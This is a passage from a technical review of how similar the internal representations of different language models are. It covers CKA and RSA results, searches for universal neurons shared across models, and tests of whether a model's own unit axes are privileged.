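Sentences in a varied set differ mainly in topic, so models could agree on how to arrange them just by separating cooking from football. Wu and Khosla tested this with groups of 50 sentences that have something in common, and found that agreement extends well beyond topic. Agreement was 0.48 across unrelated sentences, 0.50 within groups that shared a meaning and 0.46 within groups that shared a context, but only 0.33 within groups that shared a grammatical form.

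They also asked which features of a sentence the agreement depends on. *Counterfactual RSA* gives model A the original sentences, while model B gets both the originals and altered versions:

CF-RSA = *ρ*ₛ( distance in A from *xᵢ* to *xⱼ*, distance in B from *xᵢ* to altered *xⱼ* )

The score stays the same if the alteration leaves the layout unchanged, but falls if the alteration moves sentences to new places in model B.

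Agreement fell from 0.43 to 0.18 after changes like turning "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" into "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" had almost no effect, and neither did reversing the order of two sentences or rearranging clauses.

Wu and Khosla infer that agreement on these sentences depends largely on shared words. Their method may add to this effect, because averaging over all the words of a sentence can hide who did what to whom. The president and the doctor both contribute to the average, whichever of them gives the advice. The changes to negation, by contrast, replaced some words, so they changed more than the logic.

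Word order matters when changing it breaks the sentence. When one model got a paraphrase instead of the original, agreement fell only from 0.47 to 0.44, but when it got the same words in random order, agreement fell to 0.22. In the first layer, agreement was nearly as high for scrambled sentences as for intact ones, and the difference grew through the middle of the network. Early layers seem to reflect mainly which words are present.

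In a last test, both models received the same unusual text. Agreement was 0.38 for lists of real words, 0.34 for grammatical sentences with invented words, and 0.31 for lists of invented words. Natural sentences scored highest, but the models evidently share much structure that is unrelated to meaning. One possible source is similar spelling, since invented words that look alike may break into the same pieces.

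### Agreement on problems that models get wrong

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report that language models are more alike on problems they can't solve than on problems they can. If similar layers meant similar reasoning, the reverse should be true. They gave 14 models 800 questions, 200 each on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded each layer's vector at the last position of the prompt. They used two models with about 70 billion parameters as a check on scale.

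The average CKA between models was 0.897 on the 201 hardest questions, which at most four models answered correctly, and 0.830 on the 224 easiest, which at least ten answered correctly. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

These are small samples for CKA. Two unrelated layers with 4,096 evenly spread dimensions would score 0.95 on either set, more than the models did. Real layers have fewer effective dimensions, so chance may not explain all of the similarity, but we can't tell from the raw scores how much is real. Usama and Chang subtract each unit's mean and suggest that this reduces the problem, but the formula for the chance score already assumes that step.

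The gap between hard and easy questions is somewhat more reliable than the individual scores. If both sets have the same effective dimension, having 201 inputs in one and 224 in the other can change chance CKA by at most about 0.03, less than half of the observed gap of 0.067. Nearest neighbours also overlapped more on hard questions (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584), and chance overlap is only about 0.02.

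The results for single subjects are much less reliable, because each subject has only 200 questions to divide by difficulty. With an effective dimension of 100, the CKA expected by chance is 0.77 for 30 questions but 0.50 for 100. Difficulty groups of unequal size could therefore create a gap in either direction, including the reversal in mathematics.

Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly on hard questions, and that this makes their vectors more alike. In six models, attention was more evenly spread on questions that fewer models answered correctly, with absolute correlations of 0.41 to 0.48. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that evenly spread attention causes the similarity.

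They also split each model at its *decision point*, the first layer from which a simple classifier can predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The drop agrees with the 2020 finding that upper layers differ more between architectures. Much of the 0.875 could be due to chance, since the formula gives a chance score of 0.84 for 800 inputs and 4,096 evenly spread dimensions, but the fall to 0.274 is too large to dismiss as noise.

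Other numbers in the study are hard to reconcile with that fall. It reports an average CKA of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones, although many of these layers should lie after the decision point. It also reports exactly 0.000 for the embedding layer, which Usama and Chang attribute to the models' different vocabularies. A simpler possible explanation is that every prompt ends with the same token, which would make the embedding at that position identical for all questions and leave no variation to compare.

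Models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Chance could account for some of this, because Gröger and colleagues found that unrelated random networks given the same inputs reach high CKA as they get wider. But nearest neighbours also overlapped more in untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435, and chance would give less than 0.01.

The likely reason is that an untrained network largely preserves the similarities in its input, as Wu and colleagues suggested in 2020 after finding that untrained layers were alike. Two prompts that share many words remain close together in both networks. Shuffling the inputs cannot correct for this, because the agreement is real. A high calibrated score therefore shows that two models have something in common, but only a comparison with untrained models can suggest how much of it they learned.

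**A shared signal of correctness.** To test whether models encode their own success in the same way, Usama and Chang trained a classifier on one model's vectors to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. That is a gain of about three percentage points, or 25 questions out of 800. The classifier beat this baseline in 78 of 91 pairs of models, so a small effect is plausible. In describing their method, Usama and Chang do not explain how a classifier trained on one model's vectors can work on a model with a different width and different axes.

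They then removed from each model the directions that best predicted correctness and checked whether its answers changed. Only 1.5% of answers changed, but this test used the five questions that all 14 models had answered correctly. In a larger test on questions that at least ten models had answered correctly, 5.5% changed. Switching off single attention heads changed far more answers, up to 63% in one model, though a head may do many things besides signalling correctness.

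Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness without using it to produce answers. The test supports a narrower claim, because a direction that predicts whether a model will succeed may only reflect how difficult the question is. Removing that direction can leave the answer unchanged even if the model uses other shared directions to produce it.

### Why similar layers can lead to different answers

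According to its critics, CKA can both overstate and miss differences in what networks do. Usama and Chang cite a 2022 study by Davari and colleagues, who found that CKA can respond to changes that don't affect what a network does. They also cite Braun and colleagues, who proved in 2025 that in deep linear networks, the similarity of representations can be entirely unrelated to the similarity of functions.

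In the 768-direction example, each of the 767 small directions makes up less than 0.01% of the total in the CKA formula. But the next layer's weights can multiply any direction by a large number, so a small one may determine which word the model predicts. If one model stores the answer in that direction and the other stores something unrelated there, CKA still gives 0.93.

Neighbour scores and RSA have the same weakness because they depend on distances, and a small direction contributes little to a distance. Plain CCA would detect the difference, but it would also count any directions that no later layer uses, and we cannot identify those from the vectors alone.

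## Searching for matching neurons across models

Researchers look for individual neurons that two models share by running the same inputs through both and correlating each neuron in one with the neurons in the other. Whole-layer scores don't show whether such matches exist. In language models, the proportion of neurons with a close match has ranged from about 1% to 17%, depending on model size and on what counts as a match.

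### From image networks to translation models

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different starting weights. In most layers, each unit is a filter that the network applies at every position in a picture. They correlated each filter in one copy with every filter in the same layer of another, then matched the filters in two ways. *Semi-matching* gives each filter its most correlated counterpart, even if several filters share one, much as neuronsim does. Strict *matching* gives each filter its own partner, choosing the pairs that maximize the total correlation.

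In the first layer, the correlation between a filter and its best counterpart ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so some filters had almost exact matches while others had only weak ones. Matches were rarer in deeper layers. The share of filters with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 was 17% in layer 1, 37% in layer 2, 63% in layer 3, 92% in layer 4 and 75% in layer 5.

The two methods chose the same partner for most first-layer filters. Where they differed, strict matching often chose a much worse partner. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of filters for the same thing. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, strict matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated filter.

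They also predicted each filter from the filters of another copy by regression, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. In layer 2, an average of 2.5 filters predicted each filter almost as well as all 256 did. In layers 3 to 5, even regression without the penalty worked poorly, and they could not explain why. They concluded that the first two layers mix a local code, in which single filters recur, with a "slightly distributed" one, in which small groups of filters recur.

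Bau, Belinkov and colleagues applied the method to language in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). They reasoned that if separately trained models learn similar properties, the neurons that recur across them should be the important ones. They trained 18 recurrent networks, three for each of six tasks: translating English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and simply copying English. The three networks for each task learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences.

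Bau and colleagues then ranked the 500 units in the top layer of each model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Two of their scores use single units:

MaxCorr(*x*) = maxₘ maxⱼ |*ρ*(*x*, *y*ₘⱼ)|

MinCorr(*x*) = minₘ maxⱼ |*ρ*(*x*, *y*ₘⱼ)|

Here *y*ₘⱼ is unit *j* of another model *m*. If a unit's best matches in three other models have correlations of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, its MaxCorr is 0.9 and its MinCorr is 0.2. A unit with best matches of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 ranks lower on MaxCorr but higher on MinCorr, because it has a moderately good match in all three models. With only one other model, both scores equal the quantity that neuronsim averages over a layer.

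Many of the top-ranked units had a clear role. In 13 of the 15 translation models, the unit that best detected text inside brackets or quotation marks was among the top 40 by MaxCorr. Another high-ranking unit responded to numbers only at the start of a sentence, a pattern typical of numbered lists. Few researchers would think to test for that. Zeroing the top-ranked units also damaged translation far more than zeroing the bottom-ranked ones.

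Whether a unit has a close match in other models can depend on the task. One unit in an English–Arabic model was positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense verbs. Its best counterparts in the other two English–Arabic models had correlations of 0.66 and 0.57. In the French models the correlations were −0.69, −0.58 and −0.48, so the units there distinguished the same tenses with the opposite sign. The Chinese models had weaker counterparts (−0.51, −0.30 and −0.18), perhaps because Chinese verbs do not mark tense. The models that only copied English had the weakest counterparts (−0.33, −0.19 and −0.03).

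Bau and colleagues also ranked units by how well a regression on all of another model's units predicted them. This ranking favoured units that encode the current word's identity, whereas MaxCorr and especially MinCorr favoured units that encode the word's position in the sentence. Models may therefore spread word identity across many units but encode position in a few.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

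Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues carried out the first large search of this kind in transformer language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They compared five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in random seed. They chose such similar models because these should have more neurons in common than models that also differ in architecture or training text.

GPT-2 medium has 98,304 MLP neurons. Gurnee and colleagues correlated each one in copy *a* with every MLP neuron in the other four copies, over 100 million tokens (words or word pieces) of varied text. That makes about 39 billion correlations. To allow for lucky matches, they subtracted a baseline and called the result *excess correlation*:

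excess(*i*) = (1/|*M*|) Σₘ [ maxⱼ *ρ*(*i*, neuron *j* of *m*) − maxⱼ *ρ*(*i*, rotated neuron *j* of *m*) ]

*M* is the set of the four other copies. Gurnee and colleagues made the rotated neurons by multiplying each layer's activations by a matrix of random numbers, which acts roughly like a rotation. Each rotated neuron is therefore a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer. If a neuron's correlations with its best matches average 0.80 and those with its best rotated matches average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55. A neuron that matches mixtures as well as real neurons has an excess correlation of about 0, however high its correlations are.

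Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron *universal* if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons (1.27%) met this threshold. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The researchers suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size alone can't explain the differences, because Pythia-160M has the same number of MLP neurons as GPT-2 small.

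A neuron that matched well in one copy usually matched well in all of them. For universal neurons, the best correlation was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar copy than in the least similar one. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

Compared with other neurons in the same layer, universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally respond very strongly. Gurnee and colleagues measured this with *kurtosis*, which is high when rare, extreme values account for most of the variation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, while a neuron with an activation of 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest would have a kurtosis of 98. Most other neurons were close to the bell curve. Universal neurons were far above it, as expected of neurons that respond to one specific thing. They also tend to have large weights. Training penalised large weights in these models, which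 suggests that the neurons are useful enough to outweigh the penalty.

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as "the token contains a digit". They scored each test by how much of a neuron's variance it explains:

1 − [ (1 − *β*)*σ*₀² + *βσ*₁² ] / *σ*²

Here *β* is the share of tokens that meet the description, *σ*₁² and *σ*₀² are the neuron's variances on tokens that do and don't meet it, and *σ*² is its overall variance. Suppose 5% of tokens are commas, and a neuron with an overall variance of 1 has a variance of 0.3 on commas and 0.1 on everything else. The unexplained variance is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.11, so "is a comma" explains 89% of the neuron's variance.

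The main families were:

- *Unigram neurons* respond to one particular word or part of a word. They are the most common family and appear mostly in the first two layers.
- *Alphabet neurons* respond most strongly to a single letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one such neuron is universal.
- *Previous-token neurons* respond to the token before the current one, for example when it contains a comma.
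- *Position neurons* respond to how far into the text the model is, whatever the words are.
- *Syntax neurons* respond to grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms.
- *Semantic neurons* respond to a topic or context, such as places in Canada, medical writing or text that is not in English.

A neuron's output weights also indicate which next words it makes more or less likely. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers raise or lower the probability of a recognisable group of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. Among all neurons, Gurnee and colleagues found that those that raise the probability of such a group become more common from about halfway up the network. Close to the output, neurons that lower it suddenly become much more common. All five copies followed this pattern, so they had similar proportions of each type of neuron at each depth, even though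 most of their neurons had no close counterpart in the other copies.

Many of the 1,253 universal neurons are near-duplicates, so they represent fewer than 1,253 separate functions. For example, 105 neurons respond to the marker that begins a text. However, few of these neurons have nearly identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that apparent duplicates may respond differently to rarer inputs, or that the model may combine several noisy detectors of the same thing into a more reliable one.

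### When they appear and how long they last

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed universal neurons through training in five copies of GPT-2 small, using 5 million tokens. It measured the same excess correlation 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training. The table gives the percentage of neurons that passed each threshold.

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
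|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Most of the universal neurons were already present at the first checkpoint studied, a quarter of the way through training. Nandan and colleagues conclude that the neurons emerge early, but their data can't show when in that first quarter they appeared.

Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. If universal status were reassigned at random each time, only about 5% would keep it. The rate was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle ones. Some of the losses may be trivial, since a neuron whose score slips from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as lost. The test checks only whether a neuron still has a counterpart, not whether it still responds to the same inputs.

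New universal neurons also kept appearing. If 80% of the original 4.74% were still universal at 200,000 steps, they would make up 3.79 percentage points of the 5.56% that were universal by then. The remaining 1.77 points, about a third of the total, would be neurons that had not been universal before.

The final figure of 5.71% is higher than Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16% for the same type of model, perhaps partly because the two groups counted differently. Gurnee and colleagues averaged a neuron's excess correlation across four other copies before applying the threshold, while Nandan and colleagues applied it to each pair of copies. A neuron with scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 has an average of 0.475, which is below the threshold, but it passes in two of the four pairs.

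### Matches between model families

Models from different families split text differently, which makes their neurons harder to compare. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) handle this by using only the boundaries that both models share. If one model splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" and the other into "unh" and "appy", they average each neuron's activations over the whole word.

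Dravid and colleagues searched for *Rosetta neurons*, a term that *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) introduced for units that recur across image models. The 2023 method matched two units if each was among the other's five closest. In their search, Dravid and colleagues required each unit to be the other's single best match and set no minimum correlation.

They matched MLP neurons across the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families, in models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, using 10 million tokens for each comparison. Each comparison paired models of about the same size. The number of matches followed a power law:

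matches = *c* · *N*^*α*

Here *N* is the average number of neurons in the two models, *c* is a constant that depends on the families, and *α* was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Larger models have more matching neurons, but because *α* is below 1, these make up a smaller share of the total. If *α* is 0.6 and *N* is fifty times larger, there are about ten times as many matches (50^0.6), so the share of neurons that match falls to about a fifth of what it was.

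The trend also held for neurons that matched in three families at once, and it held when Dravid and colleagues relaxed the rule so that two neurons matched if each was among the other's few best matches. Image models had similar exponents, except for the DINOv3 family, which showed no clear trend. DINOv3's training puts extra constraints on the intermediate layers, and Dravid and colleagues suspect this is why.

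Larger models often differ from smaller ones in their training as well as their size. To separate the two, Dravid and colleagues used Pythia models of five sizes, all trained on the same amount of text. At each size, they compared pairs of models that differed only in random seed.

| Pythia size (parameters) | MLP neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share matched after training |
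|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent here was 0.68, so size matters even when the training is the same. Untrained models had few matches and no such trend. Dravid and colleagues also compared trained models of different families after shuffling the text positions of one model, so that its activations no longer lined up with the other's. This left only about 20 to 100 matches, again with no trend. The power law therefore depends on how trained neurons respond to the same text.

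In the 410-million-parameter models, the number of matches reached 9,770 by step 1,000, fell to 3,787 by step 10,000 and settled at about 5,200 from step 25,000 on. Nandan and colleagues' first checkpoint would have come too late to show an early peak like this. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of Pythia copies become less similar during a period that includes step 1,000, so having many matching neurons does not mean that models give similar outputs.

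### Matched neurons become more selective with size

Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity partly by whether a neuron's output weights affect a few tokens strongly or many tokens slightly. Matched neurons were more selective on average in larger models, while unmatched neurons stayed near zero on this scale. A measure based on the neurons' activations gave a similar result. Dravid and colleagues explain this result and the power law with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons, and only the most important features have a neuron that represents little else.

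Part of the rise could come from selection, because the average selectivity of matched neurons can rise when a smaller share of neurons match, even if the neurons as a whole are no more selective. Suppose a model has 100 neurons with selectivity scores from 1 to 100, and the most selective ones match. If 20 match, their average score is 90.5, but if only 5 match, it is 98. Dravid and colleagues do not compare equal shares of neurons across model sizes, so it is unclear how much of the rise selection explains.

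*Complete or Sparse* (2026) scores each neuron for selectivity, rather than dividing neurons into two groups, and compares that score with the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model. More selective neurons had closer counterparts in all twelve comparisons between four image networks. The relationship was weaker in GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama. The test for these language models used common words in isolation, so it could not detect neurons that respond to context.

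Matched neurons also become more specialised as models grow. Dravid and colleagues found the 20 passages that activated each neuron most strongly, then divided each kind of text's share of those passages by its share of the whole collection. Code makes up 12% of the collection, so if 24% of the top passages were code, its score would be 2. In larger Pythia models, the scores for code and mathematics were higher, while those for general prose and conversation were lower. All the Pythia models learned from the same mixture and amount of text, so the shift can't be explained by larger models seeing more code. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons showed no such shift. One matched neuron picked out JavaScript functions almost perfectly from a collection in six programming languages.

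### How the criterion affects the count

Gurnee and colleagues found that 1.26% of neurons in Pythia-160M were universal, while Dravid and colleagues found that 8.6% had a mutual best match in a copy trained with a different seed. The studies used different text and numbers of copies, but much of this sevenfold gap probably comes from how they defined a match.

Two neurons count as a mutual best match if each is the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model, even if that correlation is only 0.2. Dravid and colleagues report how many pairs they found but not how strongly the paired neurons correlate, so their counts may include many weakly correlated pairs.

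In principle, the rule could produce many matches by chance. Suppose two models have *N* neurons each, and all *N*² correlations are independent random numbers. Two neurons are each other's best match if their correlation is the highest of the 2*N* − 1 in its row and column of the table, which has a probability of 1/(2*N* − 1). The expected number of matches is *N*²/(2*N* − 1), or about half the neurons in each model. The shuffled test produced far fewer, probably because real neurons are not independent. If a few neurons have high chance correlations with almost every neuron in the other model, they become the best match for many neurons at once, but each can belong to only one mutual match. The chance level therefore has to be measured on the actual models.

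The threshold of 0.5 excludes weak matches, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it is arbitrary. In Nandan and colleagues' results at 300,000 training steps, lowering it to 0.4 doubles the share of universal neurons, and raising it to 0.6 cuts the share by more than half. The trend over training is similar at all three thresholds, so it is more reliable than any single percentage.

Both criteria also miss features that one model keeps in a single neuron and another splits over several. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes one such case in a "student" network trained to imitate a "teacher". One teacher neuron responded to an opening bracket before a citation. The student had a neuron for the same brackets, but the correlation between the two was only 0.39, and the student's neuron pushed the output in the wrong direction, contributing −6.2 along the teacher neuron's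 direction. Other student neurons outweighed it, bringing the total to +1.8. The student reproduced part of the teacher neuron's signal through several neurons together, none of them a good match alone, and those that contributed most responded to dashes, commas, line breaks and digits.

### What this changes about the 2020 finding

Wu and colleagues compared the outputs of whole layers in 2020, so their low neuron-level scores for transformers describe residual-stream units, not MLP neurons. Later searches found that most MLP neurons also lack a close counterpart, even between copies of one model, although there is more theoretical reason to expect MLP neurons to match. A minority do recur, and these tend to be more selective.

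An average such as neuronsim can hide a minority of this size. Suppose 5% of a layer's neurons have a counterpart with a correlation of 0.8, and the best matches of the rest are at 0.25. The average is 0.28, barely above the 0.25 it would be if no neuron had a real counterpart. Wu and colleagues tried averaging only the best-matching units, which made no major difference, so the dilution from averaging probably doesn't fully explain their low scores.

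The new counts also suggest that differences between families were not the main obstacle to finding matches. Dravid and colleagues found 2,672 matches between Pythia-160M and the smallest GPT-2, or 7.2% of Pythia's neurons, compared with 8.6% between two Pythia models that differed only in random seed. Changing the family and training text removed only about a sixth of the matches, whereas over 90% of the neurons had no match even when only the seed differed. This is a single comparison under a loose criterion.

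## Rotating the axes: are a model's own coordinates special?

The units of two models can match poorly and still match better than arbitrary axes would. To check, researchers compute the matching score on a layer's *native basis*, whose axes are the layer's individual units, and again after rotating the layer at random. Rotation leaves all distances between activations unchanged, so if single-unit matches get worse, the change of axes must be the cause.

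A third score, the ceiling, comes from the rotation that brings one model's axes as close as possible to the other's. Suppose matches average 0.20 after a random rotation and 0.60 after the best one. A native score of 0.20 would mean the model's axes are arbitrary, since randomly rotated axes match just as well. A native score of 0.60 would mean they are fully *canonical*, since no other axes would match better. A score of 0.30 would be a quarter of the way from arbitrary to canonical.

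### Outliers in the residual stream

Some early evidence on residual-stream axes came from studying individual models. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these outliers occur in single coordinates. If a model's axes were arbitrary, a large feature would point in a random direction and spread across all *d* coordinates, with about 1/√*d* of its size on each, which is less than 3% in the 1,280-coordinate model they studied.

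They ran about 131,000 tokens through this model and counted the coordinates whose value ever went above 6 or below −6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them. They also computed the kurtosis of each token's vector, which needs no threshold, treating the vector's coordinates as a sample. Without a privileged basis, the coordinates should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with 1,279 coordinates that are 1 or −1 and one that is 20 has a kurtosis of about 73. The real vectors had a kurtosis far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

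But the model doesn't need these axes. Elhage and colleagues first replaced its normalisation step, which depends slightly on the axes, with a version that does not. They then built a random rotation into every matrix in the trained model that reads from or writes to the residual stream. This made its predictions worse, but by much less than they vary between random seeds. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models predicted text as well as the ordinary one, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

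Elhage and colleagues concluded that the special axes are a side effect of training and tentatively attributed them to the Adam optimizer. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) later found no special axes in a small language model trained without Adam.

Neither study compared the axes of different models. Two models could each have a few extreme coordinates that respond to entirely different things.

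### Image networks need special axes but don't agree on them

Many layers of an image network apply a nonlinear function to each unit, so theory gives more reason to expect special axes there. In a purely linear network, the next layer can learn to undo a rotation. Brown, Vyas and Bansal tested for special axes in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They took a nonlinear image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated the first layer's values just before the nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained everything above it. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on up the network.

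Retraining could not undo the rotations. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained, and the increase was larger higher in the network. One likely reason is that many activation functions set negative values to zero. Rotating the values first changes which ones are erased, and later layers can't recover them. The activation function can also determine which axes are special. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) changed the activation function in small image networks to act along axes other than the units, and the activity lined up with those axes instead.

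An image network therefore works better with some axes than with others, but more than one set will work. Brown and colleagues paired the units of two networks one-to-one, after training them from different starting weights, and found that the match was far from perfect. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely changed the match. Except at the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones.

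Networks agreed more when they shared their first layers. Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into a second, froze them, and trained the rest from scratch. The average match between units rose significantly, in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Part of that rise may be trivial, because the average includes the frozen layers, which are identical. But connecting the early layers of one network directly to the later layers of the other also produced less error, which suggests that the newly trained layers matched more closely too.

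Khosla and Williams ran a rotation test on image networks in the same year. They chose a random rotation and applied a growing fraction of it. At the halfway point, for example, a quarter turn becomes an eighth of a turn. The soft matching score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This happened whether the two networks differed in starting weights, architecture or training pictures.

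The two studies are compatible, because units can match better than rotated axes and still be far from identical. The close match between untrained networks doesn't contradict this. Brown and colleagues did not compare the untrained networks with rotated copies, so the units may match only because both networks pass on much of the same input.

### Twelve language models and 627 sentences

De Varda and colleagues brought the rotation test to language models. They chose 12 models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and Mamba families. The first five are transformers, while Mamba has no attention and carries a running state through the text. After each block, they averaged the residual-stream vectors over the tokens of a sentence, which gave one row per sentence for 627 sentences. To compare model *X* with model *Y*, they then did the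 following:

1. Put 60% of the sentences in a training set, 20% in a validation set and 20% in a test set.
2. For each unit of *Y*, find the axis of *X* with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, on the training sentences.
3. Compute the correlation of the same pair on the test sentences, and average over the units of *Y*.
4. Repeat with ten random rotations of *X*, and average the results.
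5. Swap the roles of *X* and *Y*, and average the two directions.

Scoring matches on new sentences removes much of the luck that comes from picking the best of many axes. With about 376 training sentences and 768 independent axes to choose from, an unrelated unit's best match would have a correlation of about 0.18 by chance. On the test sentences, that pair's correlation would average about zero.

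They compared Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second copy of itself trained from a different random seed. The average score was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The native score was higher in all 12 pairs, by an average of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The difference was about 0.02 at each of the four depths they examined, from a quarter of the way up the network to the last block.

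Random axes score as high as 0.25 presumably because the layers share broad patterns. Suppose one signal, such as the sentence's topic, accounts for a quarter of the variance of every unit in both models. Any unit in one model would then have a correlation of 0.25 or −0.25 with any unit in the other, even if no two units specifically corresponded. So most of the native score of 0.27 isn't evidence that the models share units.

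The two Pythia copies support this reading. Their native score was 0.30, the highest of any pair, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it lowered the other pairs' scores. Sharing an architecture and training text seems to have made their layers more alike overall without making their axes much more alike.

De Varda and colleagues searched for the best rotation gradually, starting from the native axes. The rotation they found scored far above the native basis in every pair. The best possible score may be higher, since a rotation of 768 axes has nearly 295,000 adjustable angles and the search had only a few hundred sentences to fit them. The two layers in each pair evidently have a lot in common that a unit-by-unit comparison does not detect.

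The 12 results are not independent, because every pair includes Pythia-160M. If that model had unusually typical axes, all 12 differences would be larger, and the confidence interval would not reveal it. The pairs also don't show how well the other models' units match each other, such as Llama's and Qwen's. De Varda and colleagues' other tests help here, because they compare each model with something other than Pythia.

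### Brain responses and features of language

The second target was the human brain. In an experiment that Francisco Pereira and colleagues published in 2018, people read the same 627 sentences in a scanner, split into two sets. De Varda and colleagues used the responses of the language network, a group of regions mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. They matched each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, with a single unit of a model. Random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 on the first set and from 0.071 to 0.052 on the second. The correlation fell for all 12 models on both sets.

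The low correlations partly reflect noisy scans. De Varda and colleagues had kept only the most reliable fifth of the voxels, yet a voxel's responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at just 0.089 for the first set and 0.131 for the second. With all the language voxels, they report these scores:

| Sentences | Random rotation | Native basis | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set (384) | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
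| Second set (243) | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

The native basis is about a third of the way from random to best in both sets. The result for the second set is less secure because it becomes marginal if only positive correlations count as matches. De Varda and colleagues trace this to the largest GPT-2 model. In its late layers, all the units vary in the same direction, so they can match only voxels of one sign, while a random rotation produces axes of both signs.

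The targets in the third set were properties that people can name. Three were yes-or-no labels for whether an invented word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a category fits, as in "Consider caterpillars, and other insects" rather than "and other gems". The other two were people's ratings of about 13,000 words, one for how strongly they perceive the thing named through each of six senses and one for how pleasant, arousing and controllable it is.

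| Target | Native score minus random score | Models with a positive difference | Score of the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar (12 tests) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

Finding a good rotation is easier here than in the comparison of two models, because one axis can point along whatever direction best separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and it doesn't matter where most of the other axes go. The best rotation scores higher than the native basis, which shows that such directions mostly don't coincide with single units. De Varda and colleagues also looked for one rotation that works for all the targets at once. It did nearly as well as a separate rotation for each, with no score falling by more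 than 0.015, so the targets don't require conflicting axes.

A property that no single unit captures might still depend on a handful of them. De Varda and colleagues therefore used regression to predict each property from all the units in a layer, then used the kurtosis of the regression weights to measure how concentrated they were in a few units. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in the native basis than after a random rotation, for both the labels and the ratings.

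De Varda and colleagues suggest that such a code could keep different computations from interfering with one another, but they did not test this. The weights come from the researchers' regression, so they don't show that the model itself gets information about grammar or pleasantness from those few units.

### The effect grows during training

To find out when special axes appear, de Varda and colleagues followed Pythia models of five sizes through 29 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they compared two copies of each model that had different random seeds and saw their training text in a different order. Before training, the native score exceeded the rotated score by only 0.003 on average, which could be chance. By the end, the difference was between 0.009 and 0.017 for every size, averaging 0.014. Most of the growth came after about step 30,000 of 143,000, and the difference was still growing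 at the last checkpoint.

The raw matching scores, by contrast, rose to a peak between about steps 500 and 2,000 in all but the smallest model size, then fell and partly recovered. Scores after random rotation did the same, so most of this movement did not depend on the native axes. RSA rose throughout training in the two largest sizes.

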